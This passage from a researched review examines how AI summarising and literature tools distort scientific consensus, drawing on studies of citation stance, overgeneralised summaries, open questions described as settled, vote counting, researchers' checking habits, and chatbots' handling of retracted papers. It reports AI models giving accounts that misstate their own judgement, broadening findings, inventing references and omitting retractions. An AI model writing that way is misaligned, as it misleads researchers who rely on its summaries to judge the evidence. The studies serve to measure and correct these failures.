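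The shift does not seem to come from the labelling. A second AI judge found even fewer contrasting sentences. Three human annotators also labelled a small sample, and by their majority vote, contrasting sentences fell from 26% in the human text to 18% in GPT-5.1's, while supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. In a sample where a third of the human sentences were contrasting, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were contrasting, with or without web search.

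Two features of the test limit how far its result applies to published papers. The label "contrasting" covers any competing method that researchers try to outperform, so many of the lost contrasts were not disputes about facts. The models also had to guess the author's point, whereas a scientist who drafts with AI can tell the model what it is. The result therefore shows what models write when nobody tells them to be critical.

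If authors accept such drafts, citation-based measures of consensus would become misleading. Of the citations that took a side, about three quarters of GPT-5.1's were supportive, compared with about half of the human ones. A method that treats citations as signs of agreement, like Shwed and Bearman's, would then show growing consensus even if nobody in the field had changed their mind.

The type of citation also affected which papers the models cited. Human authors tended to contrast their work with recent, less famous papers. In contrasting sentences, the models cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors cited. The models' preference for famous work was strongest in supporting sentences and much weaker in contrasting ones, where two models cited slightly less famous papers than the human authors had.

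The models cited people further from the authors' own circle than human authors did. In a network of 2.1 million scientists linked by joint papers, citing and cited authors were an average of 3.4 steps apart for human citations and 3.7 to 3.9 for the models'. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. Only about a quarter of the human citations could be traced through the network, so these figures mostly describe well-connected researchers. Citing more distant researchers could benefit a field divided into groups that mainly cite themselves, although close colleagues also cite each other because they work on the same problems.

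The six models are no longer the newest, and the papers all come from one branch of computer science, where authors routinely compare their method with earlier ones.

### Findings that become broader

A summary can also keep the direction of a finding but lose its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

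- dropping the numbers or groups a result applied to, so that "most patients in the trial" becomes "patients"
- moving a result from the past tense to the present, as if it held generally
- turning a finding into a recommendation

In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

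The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts for which a model's summary added a broad claim that was not in the abstract. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
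| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely in every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people who try not to think of something often think of it more, but they did not test this. Where they could set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the text, the lowest setting reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

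They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. One possible reason they give is that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. The trend was uneven. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest model in the test, did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the same medical abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2.

Human experts did better than the models at summarising full articles. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which doctors summarise new research for other doctors, made broad claims about as often as the articles themselves. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones, which means that broad claims were less than 4.85 times as common. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, the AI figure would be about 55%. The comparison left out the Claude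 models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

Some of these changes are harmless. A trial that found no extra irregular heartbeats in coffee drinkers supports a cautious statement in the present tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the broader claims were true. Broader claims are still a problem for consensus, because the limits of a finding often explain why two studies seem to conflict. If one trial tested adults and another tested children, a summary without those details makes compatible results look contradictory or hides the difference in one general claim.

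An accurate summary can also repeat exaggeration in its source. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections. Several literature tools use only the abstract when a paper is behind a paywall, so they miss the discussion section, where claims are often more cautious.

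### Open questions that sound settled

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now well out of date, but a newer test with a different task suggests that stronger models still overstate what papers establish. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The 40 questions came from papers that a 2026 conference had accepted as new and that appeared after the models were trained. The models could search earlier work but not the papers that answered the questions.

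Each of the six models gave an ordinary answer and, in a separate session with the same evidence, a plain yes or no. GPT-6 Astra correctly said no for 98% of the questions in the yes-or-no format, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said clearly that the question was open. Most of the others acknowledged that it was open but described earlier papers as having mostly answered it. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 92% of the yes-or-no answers and said clearly that the question was open in 35% of its ordinary answers. The gap between these two rates was at least 30 percentage points for every model.

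The models described a cited paper as answering all or nearly all of the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions failed an independent check. When Zyskind then asked the same models to check each paper against the question, they rejected 31 of the 34, so the error arises mostly when the models write the answer.

The models erred mainly on unsettled questions. When a model had a paper that already answered the question, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers plainly said the question had been answered. A field that relied on such answers would get a fair account of what it had settled but an unclear account of its open questions. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgements.

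A fixed template largely closed the gap, raising Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. The template put the model's separate yes-or-no judgement first, then stated what the closest paper left unanswered. Only telling models to begin with their judgement helped much less, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound half answered.

The strict definition of a clear answer accounts for some of the gap. An answer that describes a question as open but with much of the groundwork done may be fair if that groundwork exists, and reviewers can accept a paper that adds only a little. AI models also did the labelling and the independent checks, and most of the questions were about machine learning. But these points do not explain why the models rejected their own descriptions of the cited papers.

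### Counting studies and weighing them

The search tool Consensus has a Consensus Meter, a coloured bar that shows the shares of retrieved papers that answer a question "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* reports a test from September 2025 in which the bar often disagreed with the written answer beside it. On whether ivermectin, a drug against parasites, can treat cancer, the bar leaned towards yes, while the written answer was that there was not enough evidence in humans. The article concluded that the bar did not seem to account for the quality of the studies.

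Adding up studies for and against a claim is called vote counting. An invented example shows how it can mislead. Suppose ten studies test whether a drug shortens an illness. Seven are small, with 50 patients each, and did not assign the drug at random. Each finds that patients on the drug recover two days sooner. Three are large randomised trials with 1,500 patients each, and they find no difference. Recovery times in all ten vary between patients by a standard deviation of three days. The same ten studies then give very different answers:

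| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Count the studies | 70% say yes |
| Average, weighted by number of patients | 0.14 days sooner, which could be chance |
| Average, assuming the true effect differs between studies | 0.8 days sooner, unlikely to be chance |
| Randomised trials only | No difference |

The second method multiplies each result by its number of patients. The small studies contribute 7 × 50 × 2 = 700 days, and dividing by all 4,850 patients gives 0.14 days. The third method, common in meta-analysis when results disagree this much, allows for real differences between studies, which gives the small ones much more weight.

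Pooling alone therefore does not settle the question. A careful reviewer would look at why the two groups of studies disagree and notice that the positive ones did not randomise patients, so those who received the drug may have been healthier to begin with. A meter that counts studies, or weights them by size without looking at their design, can't show this.

Vote counting can also hide a real effect. Suppose ten good trials with 100 patients each find that a drug shortens the illness by 0.8 days. A difference that small could easily be chance in a trial of that size, so each paper reports no significant effect, and a meter might show ten votes for no. Pooling the 1,000 patients gives an estimate of 0.8 days with a margin of error of about 0.4, which is clear evidence that the drug works.

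When studies differ too much to pool, a count of the studies supporting each answer may be the only number available. The count would be more informative if the tool showed each study's size and design next to its result.

### Comparisons with expert reviews

AI syntheses do well when experts compare them with human ones as whole texts. Specialists compared *OpenScholar*'s answers to questions about the literature with 108 answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time, effectively a tie, when it used its developers' own small model. Its advantage came mainly from covering more of the literature and organising it better. In the same evaluation, OpenScholar outperformed PaperQA2, a literature agent whose developers had claimed "superhuman synthesis" in the title of their 2024 paper.

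These systems used 2024 models, so current tools would probably win by a wider margin. But an expert who prefers an answer for its coverage has not necessarily checked whether each sentence overstates the study it is based on. Peters and Chin-Yee checked this and found that experts overstated findings less than AI did. Both results can be true, because a review can mention more studies than another and describe each one less exactly.

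*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) cites a similar result from medicine. Ten physicians rated summaries of clinical texts by the best AI models as equal to experts' summaries in 45% of cases, better in 36%, and worse in the remaining 19%. Spitale and Germani argue that this task is easier than summarising research, because the physicians already knew the background that a short clinical summary leaves out. The conditions under which a research finding holds are part of the finding, and even an expert can't supply them from general knowledge.

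Critics usually compare an AI summary with what an expert would have written, but a busy researcher often chooses between the summary and reading nothing. A summary that overstates a finding may still leave that researcher better informed than no summary would. This is a fair defence for someone scanning a distant field, but it is weaker for a specialist who would otherwise have read the paper, or for a reviewer whose text other people will rely on.

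### The same question asked again

A field would struggle to form a stable opinion from an AI tool whose answers to the same question vary. The McGill Office for Science and Society article describes asking the AI tool Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is during pregnancy. All three answers reported concerns about the child's brain development, but only the third included the important caveat that the illness for which the mother took the drug might explain the link. One answer attributed the finding of no higher risk of low birth weight to "some studies" and another to "large studies and systematic reviews", which would give readers quite different ideas of how strong the evidence is.

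The wording of the question also changed the answer. A question about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that uses suction on the skin, produced a favourable summary. A question about the "scientific consensus" on cupping produced a sceptical one based on different papers. If this is typical, scientists who already believe in a treatment will tend to ask about its benefits and receive support for their view. A shared tool would then help to keep scientists divided over the treatment.

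In another test described in the article, a medical librarian asked a question about surgical flaps (pieces of tissue used to rebuild the mouth after cancer). In Quick mode, the tool answered that one type of flap caused more complications than another, and in Pro mode it answered the opposite. The article's writer later tried the same question, and the two modes agreed. These are a few trials by individuals on a 2025 version of one product, so they show that contradictions happen but not how often. The writer also found that eight tools, including ChatGPT and Elicit, gave mostly sound answers to four health questions, and that none invented evidence when asked about treating a disease with a drug that doctors do not use for it.

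Peters and Chin-Yee found much more stability when they gave several models the same texts again, with no significant change in the share of summaries that made broad claims. The two findings are compatible because details vary from one answer to the next while a model's tendency to make broad claims stays the same. Asking a question several times may therefore reveal a caveat the first answer left out, but it will not remove this tendency.

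The wording of a prompt can change that tendency, however, and in two tests the wording a careful researcher would naturally choose made the answer worse. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Zyskind tried five ways of asking whether a question was open, and the answers were least clear when he asked directly, "Is this research question novel?"

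### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Spitale and Germani argue that shorter summaries are better only up to a point. They define a summary's value as R × U / C, where R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, U is how usable the text is, and C is the attention it takes to read. They do not estimate these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. If U is 1, a 2,000-word summary that lets a reader recover 90% of a source in ten minutes has a value of 0.9 × 1 / 10 = 0.09. A 200-word summary that recovers 50% in one minute scores 0.5, and a 40-word summary that recovers 20% in twelve seconds (0.2 minutes) scores 1.0. But if the 40-word summary omits the conditions under which the finding holds, U might drop to 0.1, which would reduce its value to 0.1.

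How short a summary can be and still be useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone deciding whether to read a paper needs little more than its topic and main result, while someone writing a clinical guideline needs the doses, the patients and the comparison group. Spitale and Germani worry most about summaries written for one purpose and reused for another. For example, a researcher might save a two-line summary while sorting papers, then put it into a grant proposal a year later. An evaluation that scores each summary against its source would not catch this problem, because the summary was good enough for its first use.

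They call this a prediction, since nobody has yet traced an AI summary from the question that produced it to the document it ended up in. There is a precedent in human writing, though. A 2009 study of all the papers citing one biomedical claim found that hypotheses had come to be treated as facts simply because authors cited them, and that these distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

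Spitale and Germani propose that literature tools report three figures with each summary:

- **Coverage** is the share of its claims that link to a source.
- **Depth** is the effort needed to get from a claim to the passage that supports it. A link to a 40-page report scores worse than a link to the right paragraph.
- **Warrant** is whether the source, once the reader reaches it, supports the claim.

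Existing tools do worst on warrant, meaning whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Spitale and Germani cite a 2026 test of 14 models working as deep research agents. More than 94% of the models' links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant source, but the source supported the sentence in 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. As the number of searches rose from two to 150, the answers looked better documented and the links remained almost as valid and relevant, but warrant fell by about 42%.

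The three figures would show a reader how far to trust the sentences in a summary, but they don't account for the papers it omits. In the example of the ten studies, a summary that described only the seven small ones, with a link to the right paragraph for each, would score perfectly on coverage, depth and warrant while still reporting that the drug works. Detecting that omission requires comparing the summary's references with the results of a full search, as systematic reviewers do.

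## What readers and researchers do with AI summaries

Biases in AI summaries reach the literature only through researchers who use the summaries and repeat their errors. Most evidence on how many do so comes from surveys of self-reported habits. OpenAI and Google have also analysed logs of scientists' chats, and several teams have run experiments in which people learned about a topic from AI or from an ordinary web search.

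### Who uses AI to find papers

The publisher Elsevier emailed a survey to researchers in August and September 2025 and received 3,234 responses. According to *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025), 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024. The most common uses were finding and summarising the latest research (61%) and literature reviews (51%). The 61% can't be a share of all respondents, because only 58% used AI. If both figures are shares of AI users, about 35% of all respondents used AI to find and summarise research, and about 30% used it for literature reviews. Elsevier weighted the responses by region, according to a copy of its report titled *科研之信* (2025), but this can't correct for bias if people interested in AI were more likely to respond.

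The publisher Wiley also surveyed more than 2,400 researchers that summer and found that 84% used AI, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*. The gap between Elsevier's 58% and Wiley's 84% is probably due to who answered and how each publisher worded the question. Wiley's figure for research and publication tasks alone was 62%, much closer to Elsevier's.

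An older survey, from June 2024, has the clearest sample. Two large German research organisations, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, invited all their employees to take part. The 6,215 researchers who completed the survey were broadly representative of the two organisations, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025). About 26% used AI at least daily and 22% never used it.

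Springer Nature's March 2026 survey of AI use received 10,480 responses from 117 countries. The Japanese article *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* reports that about 44% of respondents used AI every time or almost every time they gathered information, but only 24% did so when they reviewed papers for journals. An earlier Springer Nature survey with 3,825 responses, *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), asked researchers how they find content. The most common answer was specialist search engines such as Google Scholar, at 65%, while 23% named AI tools. Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds* reports that one in ten of the 11,500 researchers surveyed by the company Kudos begin their search in an AI tool.

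The answer therefore depends heavily on the question:

| What researchers said they do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI every time or almost every time they gather information | 44% | Springer Nature, 2026 |
| Use AI tools as one way to find content | 23% | Springer Nature, 2025 |
| Begin a search in an AI tool | 10% | Kudos |
| Rely mainly or frequently on AI to look for related research | 6% | Springer Nature, 2026 |

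"Gathering information" probably includes background questions that never lead to a reference. On these figures, AI has more influence on how researchers understand a topic than on which papers they look for. But the Kudos study also found that AI mediates a third of all discovery and that many researchers don't realise how much it shapes what they see, so they may under-report AI built into their search tools.

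Few researchers use the specialised tools that library guides recommend. When Springer Nature asked people which AI tools they used most, general chatbots made up 76% of the answers and literature tools 6%. Tests of literature tools such as Asta and OpenScholar therefore cover a small part of actual use.

In the 2026 survey, 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information, compared with 33% of those with 20 years or more. The gap arises mainly because senior researchers are more likely not to use AI at all. The researchers with the least practice in judging a literature are therefore the most likely to start from an AI summary of it.

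Differences by field are less well documented and may soon be out of date. Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*, a digest of a *Nature* report, lists physical scientists as more likely to adopt AI and researchers in the humanities, mathematics and statistics as less likely. In a publisher's survey of about 5,000 researchers, released in early 2025, computer scientists were the most enthusiastic about AI and life scientists the most cautious.

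### What checking involves

Researchers use these tools without trusting them much. Of Elsevier's respondents, 22% thought AI tools were trustworthy and 39% thought they were unreliable. Futurism reports that the share of Wiley's respondents who worried about hallucinations rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, while use also rose.

Knowledgespeak describes a survey of more than 400 professionals at universities, drug companies and other organisations in which 52% said they always verify AI output and another 31% said they verify most of it. Verifying could mean anything from glancing at a title to reading the whole paper.

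For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) posted a survey on social media and emailed it to 300 randomly chosen authors and reviewers from leading computing conferences, receiving 94 valid responses. Of the 86 people who answered the question about AI, 75 used it, and 13 of those 75 (17%) had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Even if the 75 were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 10% to 27%. People who answer a survey about fake citations may also care about the subject more than most.

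Citing unread papers predates AI summaries. Xu and colleagues point to research from the early 2000s estimating that authors had copied a substantial fraction of citations from other papers without consulting the originals. The 17% doesn't show that AI has made the practice more common, because there is no comparable figure for references found in other ways.

In about 87% of the answers to one survey question, respondents said they verified references, yet 41.5% of the authors surveyed admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that people overstate how carefully they check. Both answers could be honest, though, since most respondents got their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and someone might look up every paper a chatbot suggests but see no need to check Google Scholar. Journals may not catch what authors miss,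 because 23 of the 30 reviewers surveyed did not check references thoroughly, which lets some invented ones through.

Interviews give a better idea of why people stop short. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers in computer science, biology, English and political science, all of whom already used AI in their writing. The researchers typically worked in a cycle:

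1. They asked a model for papers, then confirmed that each one existed and fitted their topic.
2. They asked for summaries, then compared these with the papers.
3. They asked the model to draft or polish the text, then checked that the meaning had survived.

In the last step, a model rewriting a paragraph sometimes moved a citation from the claim it supported to a different one, an error that a simple reference check would miss. The researchers also split their work across several chats and tools, so they had no lasting record of what they had verified. One said of the models, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

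This researcher checked references by pasting their titles into Google Scholar, which catches invented references but doesn't show whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose looking up a title takes one minute, and finding and reading the relevant passage takes ten. For 40 references, the first check takes 40 minutes and the second takes six hours and 40 minutes. In a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, reported by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*, respondents said AI saves them just under seven hours a week and that they spend substantial time on verification. The second check would use up nearly all the time saved, so a researcher short of time has a reason to stop at the first.

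In the interviews, the researchers also complained that models treat every paper on a topic as equally relevant, and some wanted to know the author's reputation and the journal's prestige. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that supplied this information could reinforce existing hierarchies, as in the Matthew effect. Prestige bias in AI recommendations may therefore persist partly because users ask for it.

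### What the logs add

In *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output by asking it to clarify, check or revise something, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

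The one-third follow-up rate in the log is not directly comparable to the 83% of professionals who say they verify all or most AI output. The log misses scientists who open the cited paper in another window, and it counts a request for a shorter paragraph as a follow-up. It therefore can't be used to confirm or refute what people say about checking sources. To protect the scientists' privacy, software sorted the messages and nobody read them, so nobody could confirm the categories by hand.

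In the survey that accompanied the logs, about 45% of 251 scientists said that having to check or correct answers limited the value of AI, according to the Chinese newspaper report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). They had signed up for a free advanced version of ChatGPT, so researchers in general may be more put off by the checking. They also thought AI made them nearly twice as fast. Neither this estimate nor Google's seven hours was measured by timing people, and 许 quotes a sceptic, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people are poor judges of their own productivity.

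More than two-thirds of the scientists in the logs used ChatGPT to generate or refine research ideas. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that this could draw researchers towards the same popular topics. Google's respondents similarly described a shift towards safer questions. Liao says it is still unclear how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers, and calls this an important question.

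AI can also influence which ideas reviewers accept as new. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software-engineering researchers. One reviewer described using AI to search for related work and double-check a paper's novelty, while another thought reviewers should be banned from using it for that. Zyskind's tests support this caution, since models often made open questions sound mostly answered.

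Researchers' papers are an unreliable record of their AI use. Oxford University Press surveyed about 2,600 researchers in 2026, and nearly half of the authors surveyed did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Confusion about how to disclose it is part of the reason. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of respondents saw a general lack of clarity about disclosure. Life scientists described themselves as cautious about AI, but Monnerat's *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (2026) reports that, by one estimate, 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing. Using AI to polish prose is different from relying on an AI summary, but a reader usually can't tell which an author did.

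*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from the general public to compare people's browsing before and after they began using LLMs. They visited more different websites each week afterward, and the increase lasted, which contradicts the common assumption that people who get AI answers stop visiting websites. However, people may take up AI just when they start a demanding project, which would increase their browsing anyway. Visiting more sites also does not mean that they checked the sources of an answer.

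### Experiments on learning from summaries

In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad and Yun randomly assigned participants to research the topic with either an LLM such as ChatGPT or a standard Google search, for as long as they liked.

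People who used an LLM to learn about a topic felt they had learned less, and put less effort into the advice they then wrote, than people who used web search, according to Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, which excerpts an article by Melumad. The LLM users' advice also contained less information. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the LLM-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025).

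Melumad and Yun gave both groups identical facts to test whether the difference arose simply because ChatGPT supplied less material. The difference remained, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. The researchers conclude that people learn more deeply when they find and combine sources themselves.

Adding links to a summary probably helps only if people follow them. In one experiment, participants used a version of GPT that showed live web links beside its answers. Once they had read the summary, they had little motivation to dig further, Melumad writes in Gizmodo's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. This matters for literature tools because their developers rely on clickable references to connect readers to the evidence.

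The LLM users in these experiments rated their learning lower than the web searchers did, so they seem to have noticed some of the loss. This is in some tension with Messeri and Crockett's warning that AI gives people an illusion of understanding. But the result compares the two groups' self-ratings, and both groups may have overestimated what they knew.

Other experiments have also linked ChatGPT use to shallower learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but engaged with the subject in less depth. In another, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on tests than a control group that studied in the usual way.

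Results from classrooms are more favourable overall. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025, which generally associate LLM use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. The closest evidence on clinicians comes from trials with students. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials of personalised LLM learning aids, with 955 participants. On average the aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average user ahead of about 70% of the control group. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a fall of 0.81 standard deviations to a rise of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

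These findings conflict less than they seem to. A learning aid can explain a point again and adapt to a student's mistakes. Someone reading a finished summary gets neither unless they ask, and this is closer to how a scientist uses a literature tool.

### From gardeners to specialists

Melumad and Yun's participants were not scientists reading about their own field. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, they were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and some of the tasks were hypothetical. The effect did persist when the topic mattered to participants personally. But scientists have their reputations at stake, and specialists already know the main studies, so they are more likely to notice an overstated sentence in a summary.

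Expertise protects people less when they lack time to use it. In the Wikipedia experiment on Irish judges, who are experts, the effect appeared in the court with the heavier caseload. Only 45% of Elsevier's respondents said they had enough time for research. Scientists also read a lot outside their specialties, where they have less background knowledge and are more like Melumad and Yun's participants.

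The experiments provide little evidence on whether AI leads people to the same conclusions. Melumad and Yun describe the LLM-based advice as less original, but advice on growing vegetables can be unoriginal and still correct. The equivalent in a scientific dispute would be many authors giving the same standard account of the evidence, which would look like agreement even if few of them had compared the studies. However, raters were reluctant to follow the LLM-based advice, so a thin account may persuade fewer colleagues. Specialists may react differently to such an account in their own field, since they can check it against the papers.

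## Retracted papers in AI answers

Checking a summary against the paper it cites will not reveal a retraction if the reader's copy is not marked as retracted. Researchers were citing retracted papers long before they had AI tools.

### What authors cite after a retraction

*Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026) matched the retractions in the Retraction Watch database with OpenCitations, an open index of citations. The index holds 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. About a third of the citations with a usable date, 323,756, came after the retraction. The median paper cited after retraction gained three such citations, while Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism gained 1,519.

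Many of the late citations were written before the retraction. An author who submits a manuscript in March may cite a paper that the journal retracts in June, and the citation appears in October. Counting only citations made more than a year after the retraction lowers the total to 207,410, or 21%. Other rules that researchers have used give rates from 19% to 45% on the same data, so two studies' rates can differ widely because of the rule alone.

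A citation may also be a criticism, as many citations of Wakefield's retracted paper surely are. But The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that authors go on citing the vast majority of retracted papers as if nothing had happened. H. Studd and colleagues (2026) compared the monthly citations of 151 papers that had received a retraction or another editorial notice with those of control papers. The notices did not seem to discourage authors from citing the papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

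A wave of retractions raises the yearly total of post-retraction citations whether or not anyone uses a chatbot, so the total is a poor measure of AI's effect. Of the 50,629 post-retraction citations in 2024, 43% were to papers retracted in 2023. Among citations to papers retracted in 2023 or 2024, about half were to papers from a single publisher, Hindawi.

### Audits of chatbots and research tools

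Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on a retracted paper, Grok 3 based 69 (one sentence of the study gives 53), and DeepSeek-V3 based one.

The questions pointed to the retracted papers, so a good search should find them, and a high number is not a failure in itself. An answer fails when it reports the finding without mentioning the retraction. ChatGPT left out the retraction in about 28 of its 74 answers, and Grok 3 did so in 37 of its 69.

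DeepSeek's number is low because it usually invented references, which is a worse problem. It did so in 82 of the 93 answers, so it seldom cited any real paper, retracted or not. When Yao and colleagues asked about 20 sound papers, it invented references for all 20. Its low number therefore does not show whether it can recognise retracted papers.

The wording of the questions also affects the count. Weikuan Gu, who worked on the stem-cell audit, had earlier helped test ChatGPT with 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in only five cases and advised caution in three of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

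Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, compared more tools. They chose 15 papers from Retraction Watch's data, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of May 2025, and tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. For each paper they asked for:

1. an overview of publications on its keywords
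2. relevant articles on the same keywords
3. a summary of the paper, by title and authors
4. whether the paper had been retracted
5. why it had been retracted

Each question was asked twice. An answer counted as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without saying that the journal had retracted it. No tool handled all 15 papers correctly.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
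|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The three tools built for research came last. The middle column matters most for someone starting on a new topic, but a tool that searches badly can score well there, because it passes if it never mentions the retracted paper. All-or-nothing scoring on 15 papers, 13 of them medical, is too coarse to rank tools with similar results, but it does separate the research tools from the rest. A tenth tool, OpenEvidence, which serves health professionals, did well in topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

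In June 2025, journalists at MIT Technology Review found similar problems when they asked four research tools questions based on the 21 imaging papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2's ScholarQA (now part of Asta) to 17 and Consensus to 18, and none of the answers noted a retraction.

All these versions are more than a year old, and current versions may do better. The audits also start from retracted papers, which are rare in ordinary use. Retraction Watch lists about 67,000 retractions, or one for every 1,600 of the 108 million abstracts that Asta searches. The audits measure how the tools respond when a retracted paper is relevant to a question, but they don't measure how often that happens.

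### What a model knows without searching

A model without web access must rely on its training to tell whether a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for 82% to 88% of them. When they correctly answered yes, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

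The models also tended to miss the same papers. All three missed 125 of the 161 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their misses had been unrelated. Asking a second offline model to check the first would therefore catch few errors.

Asking directly about retraction made the test easier. In an earlier study, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and ChatGPT gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores.

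In Thelwall's 2026 test, models given the full text made the opposite mistake, calling a sound paper retracted, in about one in 900 answers. It was far more common when Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, made up of 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers.

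By these figures, roughly three in ten of the chatbots' warnings were false. The difference between Boldt and his namesakes suggests that the chatbots were relying partly on the author's reputation instead of looking up each paper. A researcher who dropped every flagged reference would also lose sound work.

### How a notice gets lost

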